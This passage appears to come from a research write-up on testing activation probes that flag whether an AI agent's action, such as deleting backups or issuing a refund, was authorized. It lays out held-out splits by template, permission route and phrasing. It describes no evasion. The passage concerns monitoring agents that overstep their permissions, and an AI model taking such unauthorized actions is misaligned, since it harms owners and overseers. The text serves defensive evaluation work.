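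A later version of Schwarz's paper has more encouraging results. Probes trained on 70 reviewed pairs had AUROCs of 0.93–0.98 on two other sets, of 120 and 217 pairs. This makes it less likely that probes trained without pairs failed because of the representations. But the sets came from the same project and one person reviewed them all, so they may share cues that pairs from elsewhere would lack.

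### A fair split

A builder who trains a permission probe on matched pairs needs to test it on pairs that are new in several ways. At a minimum, both prompts in a pair should be on the same side of the train-test split. Collu and colleagues clustered similar prompts before dividing their data, which would also keep near-duplicates together.

A builder might start with eight task templates, including deleting backups, exporting a customer list and issuing a refund. Permission could come from an owner's message, a policy with a numerical limit, the status of a ticket, or a handoff from a colleague. With four phrasings for each of these four sources, and five pairs for every combination of template, source and phrasing, the set has 8 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 640 pairs.

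The builder then sets aside two templates, one route and the fourth phrasing of every route. That leaves 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. Four pairs from each combination go into training, 216 in total, and the fifth is for testing.

| Test pairs | Number | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training combinations | 54 | The probe memorized particular scenarios |
| New templates, familiar routes and phrasings | 90 | It relied on the subject or the tools |
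| A new route, familiar templates and phrasings | 90 | It learned one way of granting permission |
| New phrasings, familiar templates and routes | 90 | It learned particular phrases |
| New template, route and phrasing together | 10 | Some combination of these |

The remaining 90 pairs are new in two respects and can serve as a further check. Ten pairs are too few for the hardest test, but the builder can rotate which template group, route and phrasing are set aside. With the eight templates in four groups of two, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Refitting the probe for each combination makes each of the 640 pairs fully new exactly once. Refitting takes little compute because the builder can reuse the recorded activations, but the results still rest on only eight templates and four routes.

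The usual precautions about layers, thresholds and text baselines apply to each refit. The new-route row matters most for judging whether a probe tracks permission. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe performed worse in a similar test even though it had trained on authorized twins from the start.

If the probe fails on handoffs, the obvious repair is to add handoffs to the training set. The handoff row is then no longer a held-out test, so the builder needs a fifth route, such as a grant that someone has revoked and then restored. A final test on pairs that someone else wrote also helps. For example, the builder could run the finished probe on AuthorizationPairs without changing the probe's weights or threshold, provided that none of those scenarios were used in training.
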